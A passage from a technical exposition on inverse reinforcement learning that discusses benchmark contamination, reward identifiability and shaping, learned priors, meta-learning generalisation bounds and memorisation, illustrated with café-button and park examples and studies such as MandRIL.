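Evidence from other fields suggests that this concern is serious. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for *semantic duplicates*, items that pose essentially the same problem as a test question in different words. They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of programming exercises, and for about 76 per cent of the problems in another set, CodeForces. Standard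 filters look mainly for matching text, and no single filter removed more than 6.5 per cent of the duplicates.

They also trained models on duplicates of half the questions in a reasoning test. At a realistic rate of four duplicates in 10,000 training items, scores on the other half rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on related tests mostly did not rise, so they call the improvement shallow. New questions of a familiar kind are therefore not a reliable test of general reasoning ability. Similarly, a model that has read the code of many public grid worlds might infer rewards well in another grid world but badly in a kitchen.

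Sapora and colleagues anticipated the problem and built three BabyAI levels that did not exist in public code. Two of these are not very informative, because agents trained on the true reward also did poorly, succeeding in 0 and 9 per cent of episodes. In the third, the agent had to open the door that matched the colour of a key, and it succeeded 35 per cent of the time with GRACE's reward and 79 per cent with the true one. On the 17 older levels, agents trained on GRACE's reward did at least nearly as well as those trained on the true reward.

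Contamination could explain this difference, but so could the difficulty of the new level, which requires the agent to find the key before it knows which door to open. The contrast trajectories may also have been uninformative. GRACE's program separated the expert's states from the random agent's perfectly, but a random agent may rarely open the wrong door, so the program might have achieved this without ruling out that mistake. A better test would keep the familiar levels and change the expert's goal.

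Contamination is less of a problem for the comparison in Rational Inverse Reasoning. Its baseline used the same language model, so both methods could draw on any memory of similar tasks. Contamination might have raised both success rates, but it can't easily explain the gap between 22.4 and 58.9 per cent.

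## What a prior can settle when demonstrations cannot

Some differences between rewards never affect what a person does in a given environment, so the prior alone determines how the learner resolves them. Researchers have characterized these differences, and their results explain how a learner can study thousands of tasks and still have no evidence for part of its prior.

In a simple example, a lobby has two buttons. Button a opens the door to a café, and button b opens the door to a cupboard. Visitors with the *café reward* value being in the café at 1 and pressing either button at 0. Visitors with the *button reward* value pressing a, which lights up, at 1 and being in the café at 0. For both groups, pressing a brings a total reward of 1 and pressing b brings 0, so the maximum entropy model predicts that both press a on e/(e + 1), or 73 per cent, of their visits. The two rewards are *behaviourally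 equivalent* in this environment because they predict the same behaviour, so they cannot be distinguished using demonstrations from it.

### Moving a reward to an earlier step

The button reward is the café reward plus a shaping term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), for each step from s to s′, where γ is 1 and Φ is 1 in the café and 0 elsewhere. This term adds 1 to the reward for the step into the café and subtracts 1 from the reward for the step out, which moves the reward from being in the café to the button press that leads there.

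Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping with a potential function Φ never changes which policies are optimal, for any Φ and any environment. If Φ is zero where the task ends, the shaping terms along a trajectory cancel to leave −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state. The first state doesn't depend on the policy, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount.

This seems to conflict with Fu and colleagues' finding that shaped rewards fail when the environment changes, but that failure depends on how the learner stores the reward. Suppose an electrician swaps the wiring, so that b now opens the café. A shaping term that refers to the next state then rewards pressing b, and a planner still heads for the café. But a learner that stores rewards by state and action has recorded a reward of 1 for pressing a, which was equivalent to the café reward only under the old wiring.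 Its planner now sends the visitor to the cupboard.

### One free number for every state

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, asked what remains unknown when the learner knows a person's policy π exactly. Under the maximum entropy model, they proved that the rewards consistent with π are exactly those of the form

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the states that may follow)

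where v can be any function of the state. Each choice of v gives one reward that fits, and no other rewards fit. The function v is the value the person expects from each state onwards. A person's choices reveal how the totals for different actions compare, but each total mixes what the action pays immediately with what it leads to, and the policy contains no information about the split.

In the lobby, the log probability is log 0.73 = −0.31 for pressing a and log 0.27 = −1.31 for pressing b. If v is 1.31 in the lobby and 0 in the cupboard, the formula gives a reward of 0 for pressing b, 1 − v(café) for pressing a, and v(café) for being in the café.

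| v(café) | Reward for pressing a | Reward for the café | Presses of b after the wiring changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| 5 | −4 | 5 | over 99% |

All four rows predict the same behaviour under the old wiring. The last describes someone who loves the café but hates the button.

With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent ones because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state. On a SpriteWorld map with 400 cells and eight moves, a reward for every cell and move has 3,200 numbers, and complete knowledge of the policy leaves 400 undetermined.

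Economists often supply the missing numbers by assuming the reward of one action in each state, usually zero. Kang calls this the anchor-action assumption and credits the classical result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). The assumption gives a unique answer, but not necessarily the right one. A visitor in the café can only leave, so setting the reward for leaving to zero makes the café worthless and attributes the whole preference to the buttons.

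### When the ambiguity matters

A café owner who wants to forecast next week's customers doesn't need to know why they press a. An architect who is about to move the buttons does. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turned this distinction into a test. They treat a source of data as a function f, which takes a reward and returns what the learner would observe with unlimited data. They treat the intended use as another function g, which takes a reward and returns what the user needs, such as the best policy in a new building. The data are sufficient for that use if, for all rewards R₁ and R₂,

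f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

The data can settle a question only if the rewards it cannot separate all lead to the same answer. Forecasts for the existing lobby meet this condition, but forecasts for the rewired one do not. The framework also shows that processing data can't remove ambiguity, because any two rewards that agree on a quantity also agree on anything calculated from it.

Skalse and colleagues describe ambiguity as a list of changes to the reward that leave the data unchanged. The table gives the effects of five such changes for tasks that have a fixed length or never end.

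| Change to the reward | Best policy now | Maximum entropy policy now | Best policy in a changed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the same constant everywhere | Same | Same | Same |
| Double every reward | Same | Different | Same |
| Shape it, referring to the next state | Same | Same | Same |
| Shape it, then store it by state and action | Same | Same | May differ |
| Redistribute reward among an action's outcomes | Same | Same | May differ |

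The last row applies when outcomes are random. Suppose ice in the park makes a left turn equally likely to end on paving or lawn. Adding 2 to the reward for landing on the paving and subtracting 2 from the reward for landing on the lawn leaves the turn's average payoff unchanged. Once the ice melts and the turn always leads to the paving, its payoff under the changed reward is 2 higher than under the original.

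Many practical uses belong in the last column. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated the preferences of Danish car owners under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then predicted what would happen under other tax rates. Denmark had varied the tax so little that past data offered no direct comparison. Such a forecast needs a reward that does more than reproduce behaviour under the old tax.

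### Odds that never change

Bayes' rule shows what happens to a prior in such cases. For two rewards r₁ and r₂ and demonstrations D,

posterior odds = prior odds × p(D | r₁) / p(D | r₂)

If the rewards are behaviourally equivalent, the last ratio is 1 for any D, so the odds never change, as with the gate and the kiosk in the park. An observer of the original lobby who starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the button reward will still have those odds after watching a million visits. By then the observer may predict the next press perfectly, which makes the odds look better supported than they are.

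The electrician changes this. Under the new wiring, the café reward predicts b on 73 per cent of visits and the button reward predicts b on 27 per cent. The ratio between these is e, so each press of b multiplies the odds for the café reward by e, and each press of a divides them by e. If the visitor really wants the café, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by

0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46

per visit, in units called *nats* (an increase of one nat multiplies the odds by e). Overcoming odds of 99 to 1 takes log 99, or 4.6 nats, so the observer needs about ten visits to reach even odds. Ten is only an average. After exactly ten visits, the observer has a 47 per cent chance of favouring the café reward, and after twenty an 86 per cent chance.

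Ten visits under the new wiring can therefore settle what a million under the old wiring could not. The ten visits don't have to be consecutive. If one visit in a hundred falls on a day when the wiring is reversed, and the observer knows which days those are, about a thousand visits are enough.

### Why a learned prior inherits the ambiguity

A learned prior might seem to escape this problem, because it draws on many people instead of one. It doesn't if all the demonstrations come from the same environment. Group the rewards into classes, so that each class C contains rewards that are behaviourally equivalent there. Every reward in a class gives the demonstrations the same probability, so the probability of all the training data under a prior is

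product over tasks of [sum over classes of P(C) × p(demonstrations of the task | C)]

where P(C) is the total probability the prior gives to class C. How the prior divides that probability within the class appears nowhere in the formula. Two priors that agree on the classes fit equally well, whether there are ten training tasks or ten million.

If everyone in one town has the café reward and everyone in another has the button reward, records from the original lobby will look the same in both towns. A learner that starts out considering the two towns equally likely will still do so after watching every resident there, so it will know no more than before about which reward the next visitor has.

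Now suppose the learner has watched twenty earlier visitors under both wirings, for long enough to be sure what each one wanted, and nineteen followed the café. If the learner initially considered every possible share of café lovers equally plausible, it should be 20/22, or 91 per cent, sure that the next visitor wants the café, even if it has seen that visitor only in the original lobby. A learned prior can settle a question that a new person's demonstrations leave open, provided that earlier demonstrations settled it for other people.

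The argument so far concerns probabilities, but it also applies to the losses used to train reward networks. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that with unlimited data, the maximum entropy loss depends only on the policy a reward implies. The loss exceeds its minimum by an amount that depends on how much worse that policy predicts the expert's trajectories than the best available policy does. For rewards that are linear in known features, the paper also shows that the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n with n demonstrations. This is faster than earlier guarantees, but the error measure gives no weight to directions the demonstrations cannot determine, so the guarantee doesn't cover the choice between café and button.

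### What makes the choice instead

One reward must still be chosen from each class. The hyperprior determines this choice in a hierarchical Bayesian model, and the architecture and starting weights determine it in a neural network.

In the lobby example, if the learner stores separate rewards for pressing a, pressing b, the café and the cupboard, all four can start at zero. Everyone who presses a goes on to enter the café, so the gradient is the same for both rewards and they rise together. The rewards for pressing b and for the cupboard fall together. Training stops when pressing a and the café are each worth 0.25, and pressing b and the cupboard are each worth −0.25. After the rewiring, the total reward for each button is zero, so the learner predicts an even split. It has divided the credit equally between the button and the café, although nothing in the data supports that division.

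When the reward is a table of separate numbers, gradient steps cannot change this division, because the gradient is zero along every shaping direction. The early-stopping formula gives the same result, since the learner doesn't move in directions of zero curvature. MandRIL's outer loop wouldn't help either, because shaping the starting reward would shape the adapted reward by the same amount and leave the held-out loss in the same environment unchanged.

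In a network, one weight usually affects many rewards, which can change how credit is divided between the rooms and the buttons. Suppose the visitor walks through three café rooms that look alike, and b leads to three similar cupboards. If each room has a separate number, the rooms get three quarters of the credit and the buttons one quarter, and the learner predicts b on 62 per cent of visits after the rewiring. If all three rooms share a single weight, its gradient is the sum over the rooms, so it rises three times as fast as the button's reward. It also counts once in each room, so the rooms get nine tenths of the credit. The learner then predicts b on 69 per cent of visits, close to the correct 73 per cent for someone who wants the café.

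Sharing weights therefore favours explanations based on things that recur. This bias is often sensible, but it comes from the network's design rather than the recorded visits, since a visitor who really loved the button would have produced the same visits.

Random outcomes complicate this slightly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that they add a term to the usual loss when it is calculated on a finite set of demonstrations, and that this term averages to zero. If button a opens the café door nine times in ten but opened it more often in the recorded visits, the gradient raises the café's reward a little relative to the button's. Another set of visits could produce the opposite shift, and the shift shrinks as more visits are recorded, so a learner that treats it as evidence of what people want is fitting noise.

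### Watching people in different environments

Behaviourally equivalent rewards can be told apart by varying something that affects behaviour differently under each one, such as the environment's dynamics or the discount factor. The café reward arrives one step after the press, so a visitor with γ = 0.5 values it at half and presses a on 62 per cent of visits, compared with 71 per cent at γ = 0.9. Visitors with the button reward press a on 73 per cent of visits at any discount factor, because their reward is immediate. Watching two people who differ only in discount factor would therefore separate the explanations without any change to the dynamics, if the learner knew each person's discount factor.

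Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations under two discount factors, or two sufficiently different sets of dynamics, can determine the reward up to a constant. With n states and k actions, each environment has its own unknown function v, which makes 2n unknowns. The reward is the same in both environments, so the two formulas for r(s, a) must agree for every state and action, which gives nk equations. The method fails when these equations leave more than a constant undetermined. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this failure in terms of shaping: two environments cannot identify a reward if shaping it one way in the first and another way in the second can produce the same new reward.

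Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned this condition into a calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They put the equations into a matrix and compute its *rank*, the number of independent equations. For n states, two experts identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, as required. The test also succeeded on a grid of 100 cells where moves went astray 40 per cent of the time for one expert and 20 per cent for the other. When researchers have to estimate the dynamics, a small error can change the rank, so they also give a safety margin that the matrix must satisfy.

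Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can identify the reward if part of the state evolves entirely by itself, as the weather does. A pedestrian may enjoy sunshine, but no choice of route brings more of it, so we can't infer the enjoyment from the pedestrian's walks. This is usually harmless, because a helper that can't change the weather doesn't need to know whether the pedestrian likes sunshine.

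Rolland and colleagues also give an exact condition for when a reward works in a new environment without being identified. The condition is that watching another expert in the new environment would not narrow the possible rewards any further. They tested this on a 400-state grid in which wind pushes the agent around. Experts in four different wind patterns left the reward ambiguous, but every reward that fitted all four experts gave the right policy for a new pattern, and adding more experts made no difference.

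Rolland and colleagues used the same mathematics to show what a prior can add in a model of a firm's investment decisions. The firm's productivity changes by itself, so the reward is unidentifiable in principle. With two experts, the rank was 552, but identification required 799. Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features: output, existing capital and new investment. With that restriction, the same two experts determined the reward exactly, which no number of firms could have done without it. The result depends on having chosen the right features, and behaviour can't test the part of that assumption that made the reward identifiable.

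### Choosing the tasks

A learner that can choose which tasks to observe needs few of them. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) splits a person's reward into a known part specific to the current task and a fixed part, such as caring about safety and obeying the law, which the learner must infer. In the paper's construction, the person can either stay in a state or leave for a reference state worth zero, and the learner adds a known bonus or penalty to each state. If the person stays, the state's own reward plus the bonus or penalty must be at least zero. If the person leaves, the sum must be at most zero. Each task halves the range of possible rewards for every state at once. When rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven tasks determine all of them to within 0.01, however many states there are.

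This assumes a perfectly optimal person and demonstrations that show what the person would do from every state. Much of the information also comes from the known bonuses, because the person's choices reveal how much a state is worth relative to them. The bonuses can help even if the dynamics never change. Amin and colleagues show that a learner that only varies the bonuses can identify the reward except in directions where every available policy earns the same, such as shaping. In ordinary IRL the learner is not given known bonuses, so seeing different errands in one building does not give it the same advantage.

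If someone else chooses the tasks, Amin and colleagues can't guarantee identification, but they can limit the number of mistakes. Their learner keeps an ellipsoid of possible rewards and acts on the one at its centre. Each time it does noticeably worse than the person would have done, the person demonstrates the right behaviour, which rules out half of the ellipsoid. The learner then draws the smallest new ellipsoid that encloses the remaining half. With ten features, the new one is only guaranteed to be about 4 per cent smaller in volume than the old one, so progress can be slow. With d features and a tolerance of ε, it makes at most

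2d(d + 1) × log(4√d / ε)

mistakes. For ten features and a tolerance of 0.1 that is about 1,065, which is a worst case. If the task never changes, a single demonstration is enough, since the learner can copy it for ever. Ambiguity becomes costly only when tasks change, and the mistakes it causes then supply the missing information, provided that someone notices them and can afford them.

### Did MandRIL train on new layouts?

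The same reasoning applies to the held-out demonstrations that MandRIL uses in training. If they come from the map on which the learner adapted, they can't expose a reward that works only there. If the barracks stands beside an unusual patch of dirt, a reward for reaching that patch will predict the held-out walks well. Held-out walks on a rearranged map would penalise that reward.

Xu and colleagues rearranged the sprites when they tested the finished method. This mattered because, with enough demonstrations, all the methods did well on the demonstration map, but the rival methods failed on the rearranged one.

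For training, their algorithm only requires the held-out demonstrations to be different ones from the same task. They also write that they optimise each task on a training world and check generalisation in a test world, but they may be describing the final evaluation. Their results are therefore good evidence that the adapted rewards transfer to new layouts, but they don't show why. The outer loop may have selected for transfer directly. The network's design may also have helped, because it computes rewards from what cells look like, and the thousand training tasks had many different maps. It is similarly unclear why PEMIRL succeeded with a moved barrier, because its reward has a separate term to absorb shaping.

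Anyone who repeats such an experiment could, with little effort, train two copies, one with held-out walks on the same map and one with held-out walks on a rearranged map. The difference between them would measure how much of the transfer comes from the training data.

### Keeping every reward that fits

Some researchers prefer to estimate the *feasible reward set*, which contains every reward consistent with the demonstrations, rather than pick one reward at this stage. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) estimates this set from several imperfect demonstrators. The user sets a limit on how far from optimal each demonstrator's behaviour might be, and a reward stays in the set if every demonstrator is within their limit under that reward. These conditions are linear, so a computer can handle them efficiently. Adding a demonstrator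 can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

A new demonstrator is sure to shrink the feasible set of rewards if they spend enough time on combinations of state and action that earlier demonstrators did not cover, and if they are close enough to optimal. Suppose earlier demonstrators covered ten combinations, and the newcomer spends 20 per cent of the time on others. On Kim and colleagues' scale, where the rewards for all combinations add up to one, the set shrinks if the newcomer is within 0.02 of optimal. If the demonstrators are varied enough, the set can come close to the one a perfect demonstrator would have given, even though none of them is near perfect. Kim and colleagues also construct cases where a maximum entropy learner keeps making a sizeable error while the feasible set becomes arbitrarily accurate. The maximum entropy learner tends to treat whatever people do often as good, including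 their common mistakes. However, the feasible set depends on a stated limit for each demonstrator's mistakes, and if a limit is too strict, the set can exclude the true reward.

The set never shrinks to a single useful reward, because it always contains a constant reward. Every behaviour is optimal under that reward, so no demonstration can rule it out. Someone who wants a robot to act must eventually choose a reward, and Kim and colleagues add rules for choosing one. They mention that Lazzati and Metelli choose the set's centre. Shehab and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on how to choose, and describe another approach that picks the best reward for a given application, possibly from outside the set.

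These rules are priors applied at a later stage. In the lobby, the feasible rewards allow any forecast for the new wiring, from almost no presses of b to almost all presses being b. Assuming that neither the café nor the button is unpleasant narrows the forecast share of b to between 27 and 73 per cent. Taking the centre of that range gives an even split, which gradient descent from zero also produced. Keeping the full set of feasible rewards lets the user see how much each assumption contributed. A single reward hides this, and so does a posterior of 99 per cent presented without noting that this confidence came entirely from the architecture.

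Planning for the worst case over every reward consistent with the demonstrations is rarely practical. If no demonstrator had a reason to enter a room, those rewards include some under which entering it is terrible, so a robot that planned for all of them might never fetch anything from a new cupboard. The robot needs a prior that dismisses such rewards, even though no demonstration supports dismissing them.

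Whether a prior should guess confidently or report a tie also depends on how often the guess would be right. After the rewiring, an observer who starts with even odds needs about six visits to become 95 per cent sure that someone wants the café. An observer who starts 99 per cent sure of the café needs none, and one who starts 99 per cent sure of the button needs about sixteen. A confident guess therefore takes fewer visits on average if it is right more than about 61 per cent of the time, a standard that a prior learned in varied environments can easily meet. This comparison assumes that the observer keeps watching and does nothing harmful in the meantime. A robot that is 99 per cent sure may act instead of watching, so it should treat an untested preference within a class as a tie and ask before doing anything that would be hard to undo.

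## Overfitting to the training tasks

A learner overfits when it treats a chance feature of its data as a lasting pattern. The learner that saw five walks across the paving and concluded that the pedestrian would never step on grass had overfitted to those few demonstrations. A good prior prevents that mistake, but a learned prior can itself overfit to the training tasks, because they are also a sample. If the prior was learned from ten pedestrians who all wore office shoes, the learner will expect an eleventh to avoid wet grass, even one in running shoes.

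*PACOH* (2020), a paper on *meta-learning* (learning from many tasks how to learn the next one), divides the error of a learned prior in the same way, into a part that comes from having few examples of each task and a part that comes from having few tasks. Detecting overfitting to the training tasks requires new tasks, because fresh demonstrations of a training task can only reveal overfitting to the old demonstrations.

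### How many tasks a learner needs

Most later work builds on the theory in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011), which first appeared in 2000. Baxter's learner receives a family of hypothesis spaces and has to choose one. In the park, one space might contain every reward that depends only on the surface underfoot, and another every reward that depends only on the distance to the kiosk. Tasks come from an *environment*, a fixed but unknown probability distribution over tasks. A good space contains a hypothesis with low error for most of these tasks.

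The learner can only measure this on its training tasks. Baxter proves that, with enough tasks and enough examples of each, the average error on new tasks will exceed the average on the training tasks by at most ε, whichever space the learner picks. The number of tasks, n, has to satisfy

n ≥ (256/ε²) × log(8C/δ)

where δ is the acceptable risk of failure and C measures the size of the family, roughly as the number of clearly different spaces in it. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5 per cent risk, that comes to 130,000 tasks even when C is 1. This is a worst-case figure, like Abbeel and Ng's 100,000 trajectories, and a learner may need far fewer.

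Baxter's result on the number of examples per task is more informative. When the learner chooses features for a neural network, the number of examples it needs of each task grows in proportion to

a + b/n

Here a is the number of examples per task a learner would need if it already had the right features, and b measures the complexity of the feature sets it can choose from. If a is 5 and b is 1,000, the learner needs about 1,005 examples with one task, 15 per task with 100 tasks, and 6 per task with 1,000 tasks. Adding tasks spreads out the examples needed to find the features, but it can't reduce the number per task below a.

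If the chosen space contains no good solution to a new task, no amount of data will help. The theorem makes that unlikely for a typical task, but it only limits the average error across tasks. With an average error of 0.05, as many as one task in ten could still have an error of 0.5. When each task corresponds to a person, the people with high error may all be of the same kind.

### A bound with two error terms

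A hypothesis space either contains a reward or leaves it out, whereas a prior can make it merely unlikely. *PAC-Bayes* bounds extend the theory to priors. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) Amit and Meir (2017), in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*, consider a learner that starts with a hyperprior, observes n tasks, and ends with a new distribution over priors. For a new task, it picks a prior from that distribution and adapts it to the task's data. If every training task has m demonstrations, their bound implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

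error on new tasks ≤ error on training data + √[(A + B + log(2nm/δ)) / 2(m − 1)] + √[(A + log(2n/δ)) / 2(n − 1)]

All errors lie between 0 and 1. The terms on the right have these meanings:

- The error on training data is what remains after the learner has adapted to each training task, measured on the demonstrations it adapted to.
- A is the distance, in nats, from the hyperprior to the learned distribution over priors. It is large when the learner has drawn detailed conclusions about what people want.
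- B is the average distance from the learned prior to the conclusions about each task. It is small when the prior already comes close to describing each person.
- The first square root covers overfitting to demonstrations and shrinks as m grows.
- The second square root covers overfitting to the training tasks and shrinks as n grows.

With A = 20, B = 5 and a 5 per cent risk, the two square roots take these values.

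| Tasks | Demonstrations of each | Term for demonstrations | Term for tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.14 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.45 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 1.54 | 0.01 |

The bound is useless when its value is above 1, since no error can exceed 1. In this bound, having many demonstrations per person can't make up for having too few people, or vice versa. For example, with a thousand demonstrations from each of ten people, the learner can still infer little about anyone else's reward function.

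The high values for ten demonstrations partly reflect the way Amit and Meir treat each task separately, which charges the full cost A to every one. Zakerinia and Lampert (2025), in *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes*, describe bounds that pool the tasks. The term for demonstrations is then roughly

√[(A/n + B) / 2m]

which is 0.50 for 1,000 tasks with ten demonstrations each, instead of 1.45. The sum A/n + B has the same form as the earlier description length per task, V/N + t, so only the cost of the shared background fades as tasks accumulate.

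Zakerinia and Lampert's bounds are tighter when the training error is small. With no training error and 100 demonstrations of each task, their method lowers the bound on the average error across the training tasks from 0.16 to 0.08. Earlier bounds of this kind required the same number of examples for every task, which is rare in real data. When the numbers differ, the average must weight people either equally or in proportion to the data they supplied. Weighting by data favours heavy users, so the average error can be low even when the learner serves occasional users badly.

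None of these bounds applies directly to MandRIL, because the maximum entropy loss has no upper limit. The bounds also assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, as Xu and colleagues do for MandRIL and Yu and colleagues do for PEMIRL.

### Memorising the tasks

A learner can have many tasks and many demonstrations and still fail to learn how to adapt. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that has to judge how far an object in a picture has turned from its standard position. Each task is one object, and a few labelled pictures show which position is standard. If there are few enough training objects, the network can memorise the standard position of each, recognise the object in a new picture, and ignore the labelled ones. It will then do well on every training task, but it will not have learned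 to use the labelled pictures, which it needs to judge an unfamiliar object.

Yin and colleagues define complete memorisation as

I(prediction; task data | new input, learned weights) = 0

meaning that, once the input and the weights are fixed, the data from the new task have no influence on the prediction. Ordinary checks can miss this, because the network also does well on new pictures of the training objects. MandRIL's outer loop, which uses held-out demonstrations of the training tasks, has the same blind spot.

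Something similar could happen in the park. Suppose every training pedestrian who liked paving walked in a park with a fountain, and everyone who liked lawn walked in a park without one. A reward network could infer the preference from whether there was a fountain and predict the held-out walks perfectly. Training would then not teach it to infer preferences from people's walks, and it would predict the wrong preference for the first lawn lover to visit a park with a fountain.

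The usual protection is to make tasks *mutually exclusive*, so that no single model can solve them all without using each task's data. SpriteWorld partly does this. With 1,000 random training tasks and a hundred sprites, each sprite should appear in about 30 tasks and be the goal in about ten of them, so its appearance alone doesn't determine its role. But only about three pairs of tasks should share the same set of three sprites, so a network that processes the whole map could identify nearly every training task by its sprites and output the memorised goal.

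Xu and colleagues' network design makes this difficult. Their layer sizes imply that the reward of each cell depends on a patch about 30 pixels wide in an 80-pixel image, and a patch that size seldom includes all three sprites. The network could still memorise distinctive terrain beside a goal. Complete memorisation is unlikely in the virtual houses, at least, because MandRIL did far better there after adapting than before.

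Demonstrating all three goals on every map would remove the shortcut but would require three times as many demonstrations. For some tasks, such a fix isn't possible. Yin and colleagues describe a system that suggests prescriptions from a patient's symptoms and medical history, with each patient as a task. Nobody can shuffle prescriptions among symptoms to force the system to use the history.

Yin and colleagues' general remedy penalises the information stored in the weights that the learner does not adapt. Memorising which of three sprites is the goal in 1,000 tasks takes about 1,100 nats, and raising A from 20 to 1,100 in the PAC-Bayes bound raises the term for tasks from 0.12 to 0.75. Yin and colleagues use a bound of this type to justify their penalty. They also tried limiting how much information about the input reaches the prediction, but this worked less reliably. They suspect that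 the network sometimes passed the finished answer through the restricted channel.

Too strong a penalty would erase the prior. *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (2021) places models on a spectrum from relying on a task's own data to relying on knowledge stored from other tasks, and a useful learner needs both. PEMIRL's mutual-information term pushes the learner towards relying on the task's data.

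### New sprites, familiar preferences

Xu and colleagues tested MandRIL for overfitting to its training tasks by changing the sprites. One test used 32 tasks with new combinations of familiar sprites, and the other used tasks made from five sprites that never appeared in training. In both tests, the learner had to act on a rearranged map.

MandRIL kept its advantage on the new sprites. With few demonstrations, it lost less value than any alternative, including the same network trained from scratch. Its learned features were evidently general enough for it to recognise a new building or character and assign a value to it, so it hadn't just memorised the hundred training sprites.

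The recurrent learner, a network that takes a demonstration as a sequence of positions, failed both tests. With enough demonstrations, it could fit the map they came from, but on the rearranged map it lost more than 60 units of value, whether the sprites were familiar or not. Taking all 15 steps on grass instead of dirt would lose 15 units. Unfamiliar sprites made no visible difference to the loss, so the network had overfitted to the layout in the demonstrations.

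The range of new sprites was narrow, since five sprites make only ten sets of three and all five came from the same game as the training sprites. In the virtual houses, MandRIL also remained more successful than training from scratch in buildings absent from training, completing 82.6 per cent of tasks against 76.5 per cent.

These tests gave the learner new images, but the demonstrators had the same kinds of preferences as in training. Every demonstrator in SpriteWorld, in training and in testing, had the same penalties for obstacles, grass and dirt. They differed only in which sprite they wanted to visit. The results are therefore good evidence that a learned prior can handle new images, but they don't show how well it handles demonstrators with other preferences, such as preferring grass to dirt or not minding passing close to obstacles.

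MandRIL would probably have trouble learning from someone who prefers grass to dirt. Its outer loop makes a change to the reward easy to learn only if that change helped on the training tasks, and reordering the terrain penalties never did. The learner might need many more demonstrations to reverse that order than to identify a new goal. It might also attribute the behaviour to something easier to change, such as the goal. Suppose a walker heading for the barracks crosses four grass cells that a dirt path would have avoided. Under a learned reward that penalises each grass cell by 1 more than a dirt cell, this route is about 55 times less probable than the dirt path. If the same cells lie on the best route to a factory and the recording ends before the walker arrives, the learner may infer that the walker wants the factory.

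The experiment would be easy to run because the demonstrators are simulated. It would only require swapping the rewards for grass and dirt in the test tasks and counting how many demonstrations the learner needs to infer the change.

### When the prior excludes the truth

If the prior assigns a reward zero probability, no evidence can raise that probability. The probabilities of the remaining rewards must still sum to one, so the learner can become confident in a wrong reward.

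Suppose half of the earlier pedestrians preferred paving and half didn't care, and the learner's prior allows only those two possibilities. A new pedestrian prefers the lawn and takes the paving on one walk in five. After ten walks, two of them on the paving, the evidence favours indifference over a preference for paving by about 600 to 1. The learner now assigns a probability of 99.8 per cent to indifference, and further walks tend to raise that probability.

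In general, the posterior concentrates on the permitted reward whose predictions are closest to the person's behaviour, as measured by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. This is the average amount, in nats, by which the log of the true probability exceeds the log of the predicted one. For this pedestrian it is 0.19 nats per walk for indifference and 0.83 for a liking for paving. The posterior depends only on the difference between these numbers, so it can assign high probability to a reward even when both numbers are large and no permitted reward fits well.

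A simple remedy is to mix in a little of a broader prior. Let the learner give 99 per cent of its belief to the narrow prior and 1 per cent to a broad one that treats all three preferences as equally likely. The probability of any demonstrations D is then

p(D) = 0.99 × p(D | narrow) + 0.01 × p(D | broad)

Since neither part can be negative, p(D) is at least as large as each one. The mixture's log probability for the demonstrations is therefore lower than the narrow prior's by at most −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, so little is lost when the new person is familiar. It is lower than the broad prior's by at most −log 0.01, or about 4.6 nats, however strange the person is. Both limits apply to the total over all the demonstrations.

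The next table shows the extra loss for the pedestrian who prefers the lawn, relative to a learner that used the broad prior from the start. It assumes that exactly one walk in five uses the paving.

| Walks seen | Extra loss, narrow prior | Extra loss, mixture | Mixture's belief in a preference for lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 nats | 1.6 nats | 4% |
| 50 | 9.2 nats | 4.6 nats | 99% |
| 200 | 38.1 nats | 4.6 nats | over 99% |

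The narrow prior's loss grows without limit, while the mixture recovers, but slowly. After ten walks the mixture does hardly better than the narrow prior, so it offers little protection to a learner that will see only a few demonstrations.

The 1 per cent weight is also a choice. A weight of 10 per cent would add 0.11 nats of loss on familiar people and cap the extra loss on unfamiliar people at 2.3 nats. If the two priors rarely agree, the best weight is roughly the share of new people who will be unfamiliar, which can't be estimated from the training tasks.

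The cap is also only as useful as the broad prior in the mixture. If that prior spreads probability over every labelling of a SpriteWorld map, the mixture avoids permanent error but needs far more evidence than a few walks provide. A more useful second component would keep most of what was learned from the training tasks, such as the existence of goals and obstacles, and allow the terrain costs to come in either order. Allowing for this one reversal would require only one more bit of evidence.

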